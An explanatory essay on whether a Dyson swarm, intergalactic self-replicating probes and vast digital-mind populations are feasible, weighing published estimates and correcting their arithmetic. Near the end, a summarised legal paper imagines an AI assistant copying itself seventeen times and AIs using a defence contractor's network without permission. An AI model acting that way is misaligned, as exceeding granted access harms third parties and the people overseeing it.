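By a calculation in *Ground to Dust* (2025), a full swarm whose collectors moved on random orbits would destroy itself through collisions in about the time of one orbit, which is 88 days at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Fragments could speed this up, because even a tiny one moves fast enough to shatter a large collector, according to *Dust to Dust* (2026). Armstrong and Sandberg raised the risk of collisions in 2013 but didn't consider it a major difficulty, because the collectors could follow coordinated orbits and carry enough energy to correct their course. That seems possible, but somebody or something would have to control the traffic for as long as the swarm existed.

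A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would also block the visible light that Earth's plants need, unless the builders left gaps. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that only a swarm beyond Earth's orbit could leave Earth habitable while keeping solar cells cool enough to work well. Its partial version, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would capture 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 per cent of Mercury's mass, partly because a sphere that far out has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance and partly because the design uses solar cells instead of mirrors. Protecting life on Earth could therefore mean building a much smaller swarm or one that needs much more material.

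### What would delay it, and what would stop it?

An obstacle that slows each doubling delays the date, but one that stops the doubling altogether changes the conclusion, at least for a swarm around the whole Sun.

Waste heat limits growth on Earth. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that energy use growing by about 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the energy source. At that rate, energy use would double about 14 times in 1,000 years. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take about 14 years. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around, and predicts that it will push industry into space.

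Waste heat would be a problem on Mercury too. Lifting the whole planet into space in four years would take about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If 1 per cent of that became heat at the surface and could escape only as radiation, the surface would reach about 2,100°C, well above the melting point of iron. To keep the surface at 700°C, the lifting would have to take at least 150 years. But the departing material could carry much of the heat away, since 1 per cent of the lifting energy would warm it by less than 100 degrees. Waste heat therefore moves industry off Earth and could delay the swarm by a century or more, but doesn't rule it out.

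**Scarce elements** also mainly affect the timing of expansion. Binder's solar film would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, more than five times the power the world uses now. Seawater contains more iodine, and he thinks other designs could avoid caesium. Extra copper would be harder to obtain, because ores below about 0.1 per cent copper could take hundreds of times as much energy to process, but aluminium can replace it in many uses. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in his model, so even large increases in its cost slow growth only slightly. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors would be mostly iron, which is abundant on Mercury.

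**Chip supply** is a more serious problem. Readers commenting on Part 1 argued that chip factories are too complicated and slow to build for chip production to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so producers could make up for long delays by building more factories. He also admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck within a larger industry might not show up in his data. On Earth, a chip shortage would probably delay growth for some years.

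Relying on Earth for even a small share of parts could change the conclusion about how fast industry could spread in space. If only a millionth of the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors had to come from Earth, that would still be about 165 trillion tonnes, or more than a trillion Starship flights. A small swarm could import the parts that are hardest to make, but a full one would have to make nearly everything itself, including chips or a substitute for them.

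Every fast estimate depends on **full automation**, which is unproven. Binder argues that a few tasks that only humans can do wouldn't matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move into it from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. He expects that someone would have automated the last task by then.

That may be true on Earth, but twentyfold growth is fewer than five doublings, and a full swarm needs 55. The economists Jones and Tonetti are less optimistic about automation in general. In their model, the tasks that improve most slowly are "weak links" that limit total output, however good machines become at everything else. Growth eventually explodes in their baseline projection, but output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 and 19 per cent higher in 2060. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the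 arguments, also finds high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted, because the models have never been tested at such growth rates. If machines learn the remaining tasks slowly, the swarm comes later. If they always need human help, industry can grow only with the human population, and a swarm around the whole Sun becomes very unlikely.

**People might choose not to build it.** One commenter on Part 1 asked who would want to buy a new car every other day. Others replied that governments might build for an arms race or an ideology rather than for shoppers. Binder thinks competition makes restraint very hard to maintain and that "someone would say yes" to building. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. A country that banned the robots would fall further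 behind, and an early builder might gain a lasting advantage.

His tables measure what factories buy, so they can't be used to test his political prediction that someone would. A world government, or one country far ahead of the rest, might be able to enforce a ban on automated industry. Armstrong and Sandberg set motives aside for this part of their argument. A major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation on Mercury with today's technology, but they think even that is unlikely to be attempted. Such a project would also be easier to stop than robots on Earth, since there is only one Mercury and, by the hand calculation, the swarm would still be less than 1 per cent complete after 25 years.

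## Could such a civilisation reach other stars and galaxies?

Armstrong and Sandberg propose using the Mercury swarm to power the launch of probes to every galaxy still within reach. They calculate that the launch would use about six hours of the swarm's output, hence their title, *Eternity in six hours*. Each probe would carry a replicator that could copy itself using local rock, so one safe arrival would be enough to start settling a galaxy. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task people perform.

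### How small could the replicator be?

The energy needed depends mostly on the weight of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms. They defend this figure by pointing out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, yet each can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns. The replicator would land on an asteroid, set up solar collectors and draw materials out of the rock with something like roots.

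Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. That replicator would use much more conventional technology and take 500 years to copy itself.

An acorn shows that a small seed can grow into something big, but it takes carbon from the air, needs soil and water, and never has to make a computer chip or a rocket engine. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers large replicators more feasible than microscopic ones given current human capabilities. The 500-tonne figure therefore seems safer for planning, although nobody has built a machine of any weight that can copy itself from raw rock.

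### Braking

A probe that can't stop will fly straight through its target galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes brake with rockets, and the relativistic rocket equation shows how much fuel that takes:

v = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀ / m₁))

Here v is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c, m₀ is the mass when braking begins and m₁ is the mass when it ends. Because tanh never reaches 1, v stays below c. For a fusion rocket they take u to be 0.0843. If v is 80 per cent of c, m₀ must be about 450,000 times m₁, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of nearly 14 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

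The probe's weight at launch depends greatly on the speed of its exhaust. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) describes Daedalus, a fusion starship that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s. Its exhaust would leave at 3.3 per cent of light speed. With an exhaust that fast, the 15-tonne probe would have to weigh nearly 9 billion tonnes with its fuel.

The engine also has to shrink as it works. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machinery makes up 5 per cent of the rocket and that the probe gradually uses this machinery up as propellant. If that proportion holds throughout, the fusion engine weighs about 50 grams when the whole probe is down to one kilogram and still moving at 29 per cent of light speed. Nobody has built a fusion rocket engine of any size.

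Their fusion fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, releases most of its energy in neutrons, which magnets can't steer into an exhaust. But tritium decays into helium-3 with a half-life of about 12 years, so after the journey the probe would arrive with deuterium and helium-3. That mixture releases slightly more energy, in charged particles that magnets can steer, though it needs a higher temperature to burn.

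A probe could save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field drags against charged particles in space. Bailer-Jones says such sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even with materials that don't exist yet. That is far too heavy for a craft of a few grams, but a 15-tonne probe might carry one in place of some of its fuel. Cosmic expansion would greatly slow probes bound for the most distant galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg imagine sending one-kilogram probes there without a main rocket.

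### Dust

At these speeds a speck of dust hits like a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, roughly a grenade blast. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy. They get around this by launching spares. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed, R is about 31, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy. At the lower speeds, two are enough.

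The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many large grains, the farthest galaxies would need some 700 trillion probes each. Armstrong and Sandberg say it would then be problematic even to leave the Local Group, the group of about 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together. But by their own formula, a galaxy a billion light years away would need only about 13 probes even with that much dust.

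They also assume that the probe can pack itself into a shape with a front of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 15-tonne probe of that width with the density of water would be 150 kilometres long. If the front were one square metre instead, two probes per galaxy would be enough, by the same dust model, only if each could survive a blast of several tonnes of TNT.

Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that this may make direct launches from the Sun unfeasible, and suggest staging posts outside the Milky Way, which slower probes would have to reach first. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a fast probe over the 4.25 light years to the nearest star. At that rate, a thousand light years of similar dust would remove about 12 centimetres.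 Gas is also a hazard. It would barely slow a large craft near light speed, but the hull would absorb tens of megawatts, according to *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026).

Travelling more slowly makes it much easier to protect a craft from dust. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) cites work in which shielding adds fairly little weight below about a fifth of light speed. Bailer-Jones thinks a centimetre of graphite or quartz would protect a craft bound for the nearest stars against all but the largest grains. This relies on simulations, since nobody has tested dust impacts even at 5 to 10 per cent of light speed.

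### Where the six hours come from

The probes in this plan use their rockets only for braking. If the fusion probe also had to launch itself, its mass ratio of 450,000 would be squared, and it would weigh about 6 million tonnes. A fixed launcher would launch the probes instead, perhaps a coilgun, a line of electromagnets that pulls the probe along. Even if it accelerated the probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, the coilgun would have to be about 60 million kilometres long, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. Lasers or particle beams could launch the probes without such a long structure.

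The energy for the fusion case works out as follows:

1. A 15-tonne probe moving at 80 per cent of light speed has 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy.
2. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies makes 1.52 billion probes, with a total of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.
3. The launcher wastes half of its energy, so it needs 2.74 × 10³⁰ joules.
4. The swarm delivers a third of the Sun's output, or 1.27 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing one by the other gives 21,600 seconds, which is six hours.

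Launching just one of these probes would take all the power humanity used in 2012 for more than three years.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No braking rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Farthest reach, in billions of light years | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies reached | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
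| Launch time, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Launch time, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The preprint has two slips in its figures. It gives the one-kilogram probe's kinetic energy as ten times the correct value of 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules, although the total is right. It also once gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs instead of gigaparsecs.

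The replicator in the last row of the table weighs 500 tonnes, about 17 million times more than the 30-gram one. Everything else grows in proportion, so six hours becomes 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg rightly say that this is still very short on a cosmic scale. But each fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes, and the launches would use the swarm's entire output for all that time, so the project would no longer be a minor one for a civilisation.

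### The part of the universe still within reach

No probe could reach most of the galaxies we can see, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even light leaving Earth today will never reach places now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can observe. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower partly because they count only bright galaxies. *The Expanding Universe* (2025) puts the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does, and notes that most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond it.

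The reachable region shrinks because light that leaves next year will stay about a light year behind light that leaves now, measured in today's distances, and so will never reach some places the earlier light can. The radius, now 16.5 billion light years, therefore falls by about one light year a year. This removes about one part in 5 billion of the volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. About two millionths of the galaxies would be lost during the 11,400-year launch, about 0.02 per cent in a million years and about 20 per cent in a billion. In around 150 billion years, only the Local Group will still be reachable.

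A ship that kept up 10 per cent of light speed could get only a tenth as far as light, which gives it a thousandth of the volume. Keeping up speed is difficult because cosmic expansion slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe starts at 80 per cent of light speed and never gets beyond 7.6 billion light years. A craft that maintained that speed, by stopping in galaxies along the way and launching again, would get to about 13.2 billion light years by Ord's rule.

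Settlements that far apart could hardly be called one civilisation. Anything that travels past half the radius of the reachable universe can never return or report home. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if the frontier moves faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, signals from most of the volume eventually settled will never reach the home galaxy.

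All these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Ord says the measurements fit this to within about 10 per cent. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the number of galaxies within reach would have no finite limit.

### Filling one galaxy

Settling the Milky Way would be far easier than reaching other galaxies, because none of it is moving out of reach and probes can travel slowly enough to survive collisions with dust. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for self-replicating probes to fill the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg cite 50 million to 1 billion years for a slower spread.

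Probes could spend more time building their successors than travelling. Suppose they travel at a tenth of light speed in hops of ten light years, and stop for 500 years each time to build the next generation, as Freitas's design would. Crossing 100,000 light years takes a million years of flight, and the 10,000 stops take another five million. Doubling the speed would save only half a million years, so speeding up construction would help more. Ellery cites a study in which the choice of propulsion changes the total time by a factor of about 100. Even so, 100 times 4 million years is only about 4 per cent of the galaxy's age.

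Settlement takes much longer if each colony waits until it is crowded before founding another. Ellery expects this delay with worldships, slow habitats that would carry living people for generations. Self-replicating probes would not need to wait, because a planetary system contains far more material than they need to copy themselves.

### Passengers made of data

Ellery thinks probes would have to go ahead of worldships carrying biological humans to find destinations with the right resources, and that self-replicating machines would then build habitats for the people who arrived. Ord expects journeys between galaxies to be particularly hard for biological humans.

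Settlement can spread as fast as exploration if the passengers are digital, because they don't have to wait for breathable air or a harvest. In Wiley's scenario for a fully computerised civilisation, explorers and settlers travel on the same ships. When a ship arrives, its machines start building the next ships while the new colony grows.

The passengers would also weigh almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg put one human brain at about 100 terabytes. By 2012, researchers had stored a few megabits in DNA at a density that would fit about 750,000 people in one gram. If a brain needs one to three petabytes, as the *State of Brain Emulation* report suggests for a running model, a gram would still hold at least 25,000. The computers to run them would be much heavier, but they could be built at the destination.

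Once a colony had a receiver, more people could travel there as data sent by laser. Bailer-Jones estimates the data rates of two possible links across the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. A modest system with a 30-metre receiver would carry 266 bits per second, and one with a receiving array equivalent to a telescope ten kilometres wide would carry 390 million. Sending a person stored as 100 terabytes of data would take about 95,000 years over the first link and 24 days over the second.

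### Copies of copies, and very old machines

Carl Sagan and William Newman worried that a copying error could make a probe multiply like a cancer until it had consumed the galaxy. Wiley replies that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Engineers could also add checks that stop a faulty copy from working. The comparison is encouraging, but it assumes that copying an entire factory would be about as reliable as copying a cell, which nobody has tested.

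The astrophysicist Christopher Chyba and the planetary scientist Kevin Hand worried instead that mutant probes might start preying on the others and hold back the expansion. Wiley thinks the mutants would rarely catch the other probes, which would be leaving in every direction at top speed.

Ellery proposes several layers of error correction, plus a limit on the number of generations, like the one that stops most human cells from dividing forever. The limit would do little good if probes spread by short hops. It would have to allow 10,000 generations for probes to cross the galaxy in my ten-light-year example, but a faulty probe that made two copies of itself each generation would have more descendants than the galaxy has stars after 37 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches need only two or three generations to reach nearly every star, so errors have few chances to build up,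 but every new colony has to build its own launcher.

Ageing may be a harder problem than copying. Even at 80 per cent of light speed, a probe would take at least 1.25 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that contents inert enough to survive a trip between stars could probably survive a longer one, but radiation damage accumulates with time. They also assume that the probe repairs minor damage on the way, but then it isn't inert, and it would need a power source that lasts a billion years far from any star. Stopping more often would cut each flight to millions of years, which is still a very long time for a machine to last. Voyager 1 has lasted almost 50 years, and Bailer-Jones expects it to stop working within a few more.

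### What physics permits and what people are likely to build

This plan breaks no known law of physics, which is all that exploratory engineering is meant to show. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg describes his work as finding out where the limits are, since nobody knows what future people will want. He and Armstrong say they don't expect colonisation of the universe to happen in exactly this way.

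Present technology is far from able to reach even the nearest star. Getting to Proxima Centauri in 50 years means travelling at 8.5 per cent of light speed, about 1,500 times as fast as Voyager 1. Daedalus, a proposed fusion-powered probe, would have weighed more than 50,000 tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel, and exploded 250 fuel pellets a second for four years. Laser fusion experiments have so far released about one ten-thousandth as much energy per pellet as Daedalus would need, and the leading laboratory fires one or two pellets a day. Daedalus would also only have flown past its target. To stop there with the same exhaust speed, it would have to square its mass ratio, which is its mass with fuel divided by its mass without.

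A spacecraft with a very light sail could be pushed by a laser and would not need to carry fuel. A ten-gram sail would need about 11 gigawatt-hours to reach the same 8.5 per cent, and the laser would have to deliver this within minutes, before the sail got too far away for the beam to stay focused. This would require something like a 100-gigawatt laser and an array of telescopes a kilometre wide. The most powerful lasers that can run for long periods produce about one megawatt.

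Ellery cites a forecast that interstellar propulsion could be practical within half a century. Bailer-Jones says it may take many decades before anyone can send an uncrewed craft to the nearest stars. Given those gaps, the second estimate seems sounder. Settling the galaxy would also require self-replicating machines and a way for craft to stop at their destinations, and the intergalactic plan also needs machines that still work after a billion years. The first craft to reach another star is therefore most likely to be a sail carrying a few grams of instruments. It would have no way to brake, so its visit would last only a few hours.

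## How many digital minds could there be?

The first digital minds would run in data centres on Earth, and the Sun alone gives off enough energy for an enormous number of them, so a large population doesn't depend on reaching other stars. A digital population could also grow much faster than any biological one. The world's population took 48 years to double from 4 billion to 8 billion. Copying a one-terabyte AI model over a fast data-centre link, at 100 gigabytes a second, takes ten seconds. If the model and all its copies were copied again in each round, there would be a billion of them after 30 rounds, or five minutes. A brain emulation stored as 100 terabytes would take a little over eight hours to reach the same number.

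But a stored copy does nothing until a computer runs it. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, say that software is quick and easy to reproduce if hardware is available. The population would probably jump at first and then grow only as fast as the supply of chips and electricity. The jump could be large. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents pointed out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first digital mind could soon run thousands to millions of copies.

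### The next 25 years

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries to estimate numbers up to 2050. He doesn't try to predict which systems will feel anything. He counts AI systems that have enough of five observable traits to be natural candidates for moral concern:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality of its own
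- an ability to act in an open-ended environment, physical or digital
- a capacity to learn and change
- general intelligence

Each trait scores 1, 2 or 3. Shiller squares the total, because he thinks the traits matter more in combination, and then divides by 225, the highest possible result. A virtual friend scores 14, which makes it 87 per cent "minded", and a virtual employee scores 9, or 36 per cent. A program that gives clever answers but has no stable goals or personality barely counts as minded.

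His first method starts from demand. He considers 16 uses, including virtual friends, robot pets, military drones and "simulants", which live in simulated worlds for people to watch or study. For each use, he estimates when a good product will appear, how many customers might want it, how quickly it will spread, and what share of the products will have minds. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from his ranges and records the results.

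| Year | Medians added together | Averages added together | High estimates added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

In the abstract of the report, Shiller mentions only "hundreds of millions" by 2050, but says in the summary that there could be billions, which fits these totals better.

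The averages are so much higher than the medians because a few unlikely outcomes involve huge numbers. For example, the number of virtual employees in 2050 has a median of zero but an average of more than a billion. The median is zero because companies may well automate office work without creating anything that resembles a person.

Adding the medians probably makes the total too low. Suppose ten uses each had an independent 30 per cent chance of producing a billion minds and otherwise produced none. Each median would be zero, and so would their sum, but there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least a billion minds. Adding the high estimates probably makes the total too high, because it assumes that every use does exceptionally well at once.

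Shiller's second method starts from supply. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a second by 2050. If 0.01 per cent of that went to minded systems, the number running at once would depend on how much computing each one needed:

- About 2.3 billion, if each needs as much as a small language model producing 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.
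- About 3 million, if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for matching a human brain.
- About 300, if each needs the 10¹⁹ operations a second that the *State of Brain Emulation* researchers estimate for a detailed model of a human brain.

Depending on his assumptions, Shiller's estimates for 2050 range from about a thousand to more than 200 trillion minded systems. This range is too wide to predict how many there will be, but it supports his weaker conclusion that computing power probably won't be the main limit. Most of these systems would also be switched off much of the time. He expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week, so hardware that could run one continuously could serve 28 if their owners used them at different times.

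Shiller's demand figures assume that AI systems will exist to serve people, which may limit how many are wanted. Someone who already has three virtual friends, for example, may not want a fourth. Shiller says his model leaves out AIs that are free to reproduce, and he doesn't try to work out how AGI might change the trend. These are two of the main reasons to expect a much larger population.

Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought a trillion digital minds might be possible soon after the first one. If each needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they would need 10²⁷, about 30 times the combined capacity of all AI chips in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050. Better software could reduce the number of chips needed, but a trillion human-scale minds by 2050 would still require something like an industrial explosion.

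### How many minds could one star support?

Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm gives a simple way to estimate a long-run figure:

1. The swarm would deliver a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶.
2. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.
3. Dividing one by the other gives about 6 × 10²⁴ minds at once, or nearly 800 trillion for every person alive today.

The human brain runs a mind on 20 watts, but a computer might need more power to do the same. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, draws about 1,000 watts and performs at most 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that efficiency, running a mind would take about 220 watts before cooling if it needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and about 2.2 million watts if it needs 10¹⁹.

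Future computers should do better, and physics sets a limit on how much better ordinary ones can get. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Before erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow that disorder to vanish, so it has to leave as heat. The minimum amount is

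E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 27°C, or 300 kelvins, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Suppose a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and each operation erases 100 bits, which is only a guess. The mind would then need at least 0.0003 watts, some 70,000 times less than a brain uses.

| Power per mind | Where the figure comes from | Minds around the Sun at once |
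|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million watts | 10¹⁹ operations a second on a B200 chip | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 220 watts | 10¹⁵ operations a second on the same chip | 6 × 10²³ |
| 20 watts | A human brain | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.3 watts | A small language model on the same chip, if such a thing could be a mind | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.0003 watts | Landauer's limit at 27°C, with 100 bits erased per operation | 4 × 10²⁹ |

The most and least efficient minds in this table differ by a factor of several billion, but even if all were the least efficient kind, there would be about seven billion of them for every person alive today.

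Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could reverse its steps instead of erasing information might use less energy than the limit, though no practical computer works this way. The limit also falls with temperature, but a colder swarm would need far larger radiators.

Material could run out before energy. If the hardware for each mind weighed 1.4 kilograms, as a human brain does, 6 × 10²⁴ minds would weigh about one and a half times as much as the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors use half of Mercury, and the other half would provide only 26 grams per mind. If computers ran at Landauer's limit, the energy would support many more minds, and the same material would provide less than half a milligram for each. The last row of the table is therefore much less believable than the middle one, unless builders took apart much bigger planets or made computers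 almost weightless.

### From one planet to the reachable universe

These figures are for minds alive at one moment. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates how many lives there could be over the whole future. It multiplies the number of lives each century by the number of centuries, and treats each digital mind running at a given time as one life per century.

| Where civilisation stays | How long it lasts | Biological lives per century | Biological lives in total | Digital lives per century | Digital lives in total |
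|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system | 2.5 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe | 2.5 trillion years | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

Newberry rounds heavily, and the figures in his text and summary table sometimes differ by a factor of ten or more. The totals here come from the table.

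The duration for Earth is a rough estimate of how long humanity would last if only natural disasters threatened it. For the solar system, Newberry takes roughly the midpoint between one million years and the five billion that the Sun has left. For anything larger, he starts from the ten trillion years until stars stop forming, takes the midpoint again, and halves it because empty space may be unstable and could collapse. He assumes that the galaxy can support the same population throughout, which is generous, because bright stars like the Sun will have burned out long before the end of that period.

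A civilisation that left Earth and captured all the Sun's light could support about two billion times as many lives per century, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of that light. Using every star in the galaxy would multiply that number by at least 100 billion, and using every reachable galaxy would multiply it by several billion again.

Newberry's biological figures in the last two rows seem to be wrong. He says he multiplies the solar system's capacity, 2 × 10¹⁹ lives a century, by the number of stars in the galaxy. This gives 2 × 10³⁰ lives a century, about 200,000 times the 10²⁵ he reports. By his method, the totals should be about 5 × 10⁴⁰ biological lives for the Milky Way and 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the reachable universe. Digital lives would then outnumber biological ones by several thousand to one in those futures, compared with a billion to one in his published figures.

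That ratio of several thousand comes from how much sunlight each kind of life needs. Earth receives about 16 megawatts of sunlight for each of the 11 billion people Newberry expects it to support. Wordsworth says each person in an industrialised country needs an area of land that receives a similar amount. Newberry assumes that each digital mind uses 20 watts and that digital minds get only 1 per cent of the available energy, so each requires 2,000 watts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a third instead of 1 per cent, which is why Newberry's figure for the solar system is lower than 6 × 10²⁴.

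Nick Bostrom's best-known totals, which Newberry quotes from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are at least 10³⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁸ lives if digital people are included. Bostrom's biological figure is much lower than Newberry's mainly because he assumes only a billion lives per century around each star, fewer people than live on Earth now. His digital figure is 10,000 times higher than Newberry's. Newberry's figure would match it if digital minds used all the starlight instead of 1 per cent and ran on a fifth of a watt each, which is still well above Landauer's limit. Both of Bostrom's totals are estimates of how many lives are possible, not forecasts.

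Newberry weights the scenarios by how likely they are and expects the future to hold about 10³⁰ lives. He also considers a very sceptical reader who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system and no chance of going further, and expects almost no resources to go to digital minds. His model produces 10²⁸ lives from these assumptions, but a ten-thousandth of 10²⁷ is only 10²³. The difference may come from the wide ranges in his model, or it may be another mistake. Even 10²³ is about a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

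Some philosophers doubt numbers this large because of their size alone, using what is called the "doomsday argument". About 100 billion people have been born so far. If there will be 10³⁰ in all, we are among the first ten-millionth of a trillionth of them. These philosophers think that would be an extraordinary coincidence, so we should expect far fewer people to come.

Newberry replies that a larger total also makes it more likely that any of us would exist, and that on one view of probability the two effects cancel exactly. Philosophers still disagree about this reply, but it is better than his second, which is that the argument is at most a starting point that other evidence can change. The second reply is weak because evidence about rockets and computers could hardly outweigh such long odds.

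### What a head count leaves out

All these totals assume that we can tell where one mind ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's home internet. Months later, FBI agents arrive because one or more AIs involved in the job used a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one AI or eighteen, and other companies' AIs were working with them.

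Arbel and colleagues would count AIs by their goals. If a group of AIs has the same goals and shares the same resources, a court can deter all of them by taking some of those resources, so the law can treat them as one. This makes sense for deciding who should pay damages, but it doesn't tell us how many minds could suffer, because copies with a single goal could still suffer separately, if they can suffer at all.

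*Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines the individuation problem as how to tell which processes and outputs of language models belong to the same mind. Different ways of grouping them give very different numbers of minds for the same computers. One model can talk to many people at once, and a single conversation can move between chips in different places. Shiller counts users' relationships, so a model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. One of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought experience might be scattered across many brief moments, and another suggested that a company's data centres might together have one very important experience.

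Digital minds could run at different speeds, so years of experience are a better measure for comparing populations than the number of minds. A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would use roughly 1,000 times as much power, so the Sun could support only a thousandth as many. But each would experience 1,000 years in each calendar year, so the total amount of experience would be about the same.

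Digital minds could spend some of their time paused. If each ran for one day in a hundred, the same computers could support a hundred times as many individuals without creating any more experience. A paused mind needs storage but almost no power, so an archive could hold far more minds than could run at once.

Merging is harder to handle. If a mind splits into two for an afternoon and the copies then combine their memories, the population goes from one to two and back to one, and it isn't obvious whether anyone has died. Counting years of experience doesn't settle how to count identical copies either. Spacecraft often run the same calculation on three computers in case radiation corrupts one of them. If the calculation were a mind, some people would say there were three experiences and others only one, and this safeguard could triple the official population without adding any new thoughts.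 Ordinary copies avoid this puzzle as soon as they see different things.

Designers might also prefer a few enormous minds to many human-sized ones. A mind that used a trillion watts would need as much power as 50 billion human brains, and the Sun could support about 130 trillion such minds. A single mind could also span the whole swarm, but light takes more than six minutes to cross it, so the mind's parts would be slow to coordinate. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would matter much in the first decade, but that is weak evidence about what designers might prefer after a million years.

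### What would decide the actual number?

In the near term, the number depends mostly on what work people want done and whether a mind is the best tool for it. Shiller suggests that a small number of AI overseers might manage huge numbers of specialised programs that are nothing like people. Companies may also avoid making their AI workers seem human, because customers don't want to feel that they own slaves. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions on the subject, points out that if conscious AI were profitable to build, the number could rise very quickly unless something held it back. Demand for research may be unlimited, unlike demand for AI friends, which is limited by the number of people and the hours in their day.

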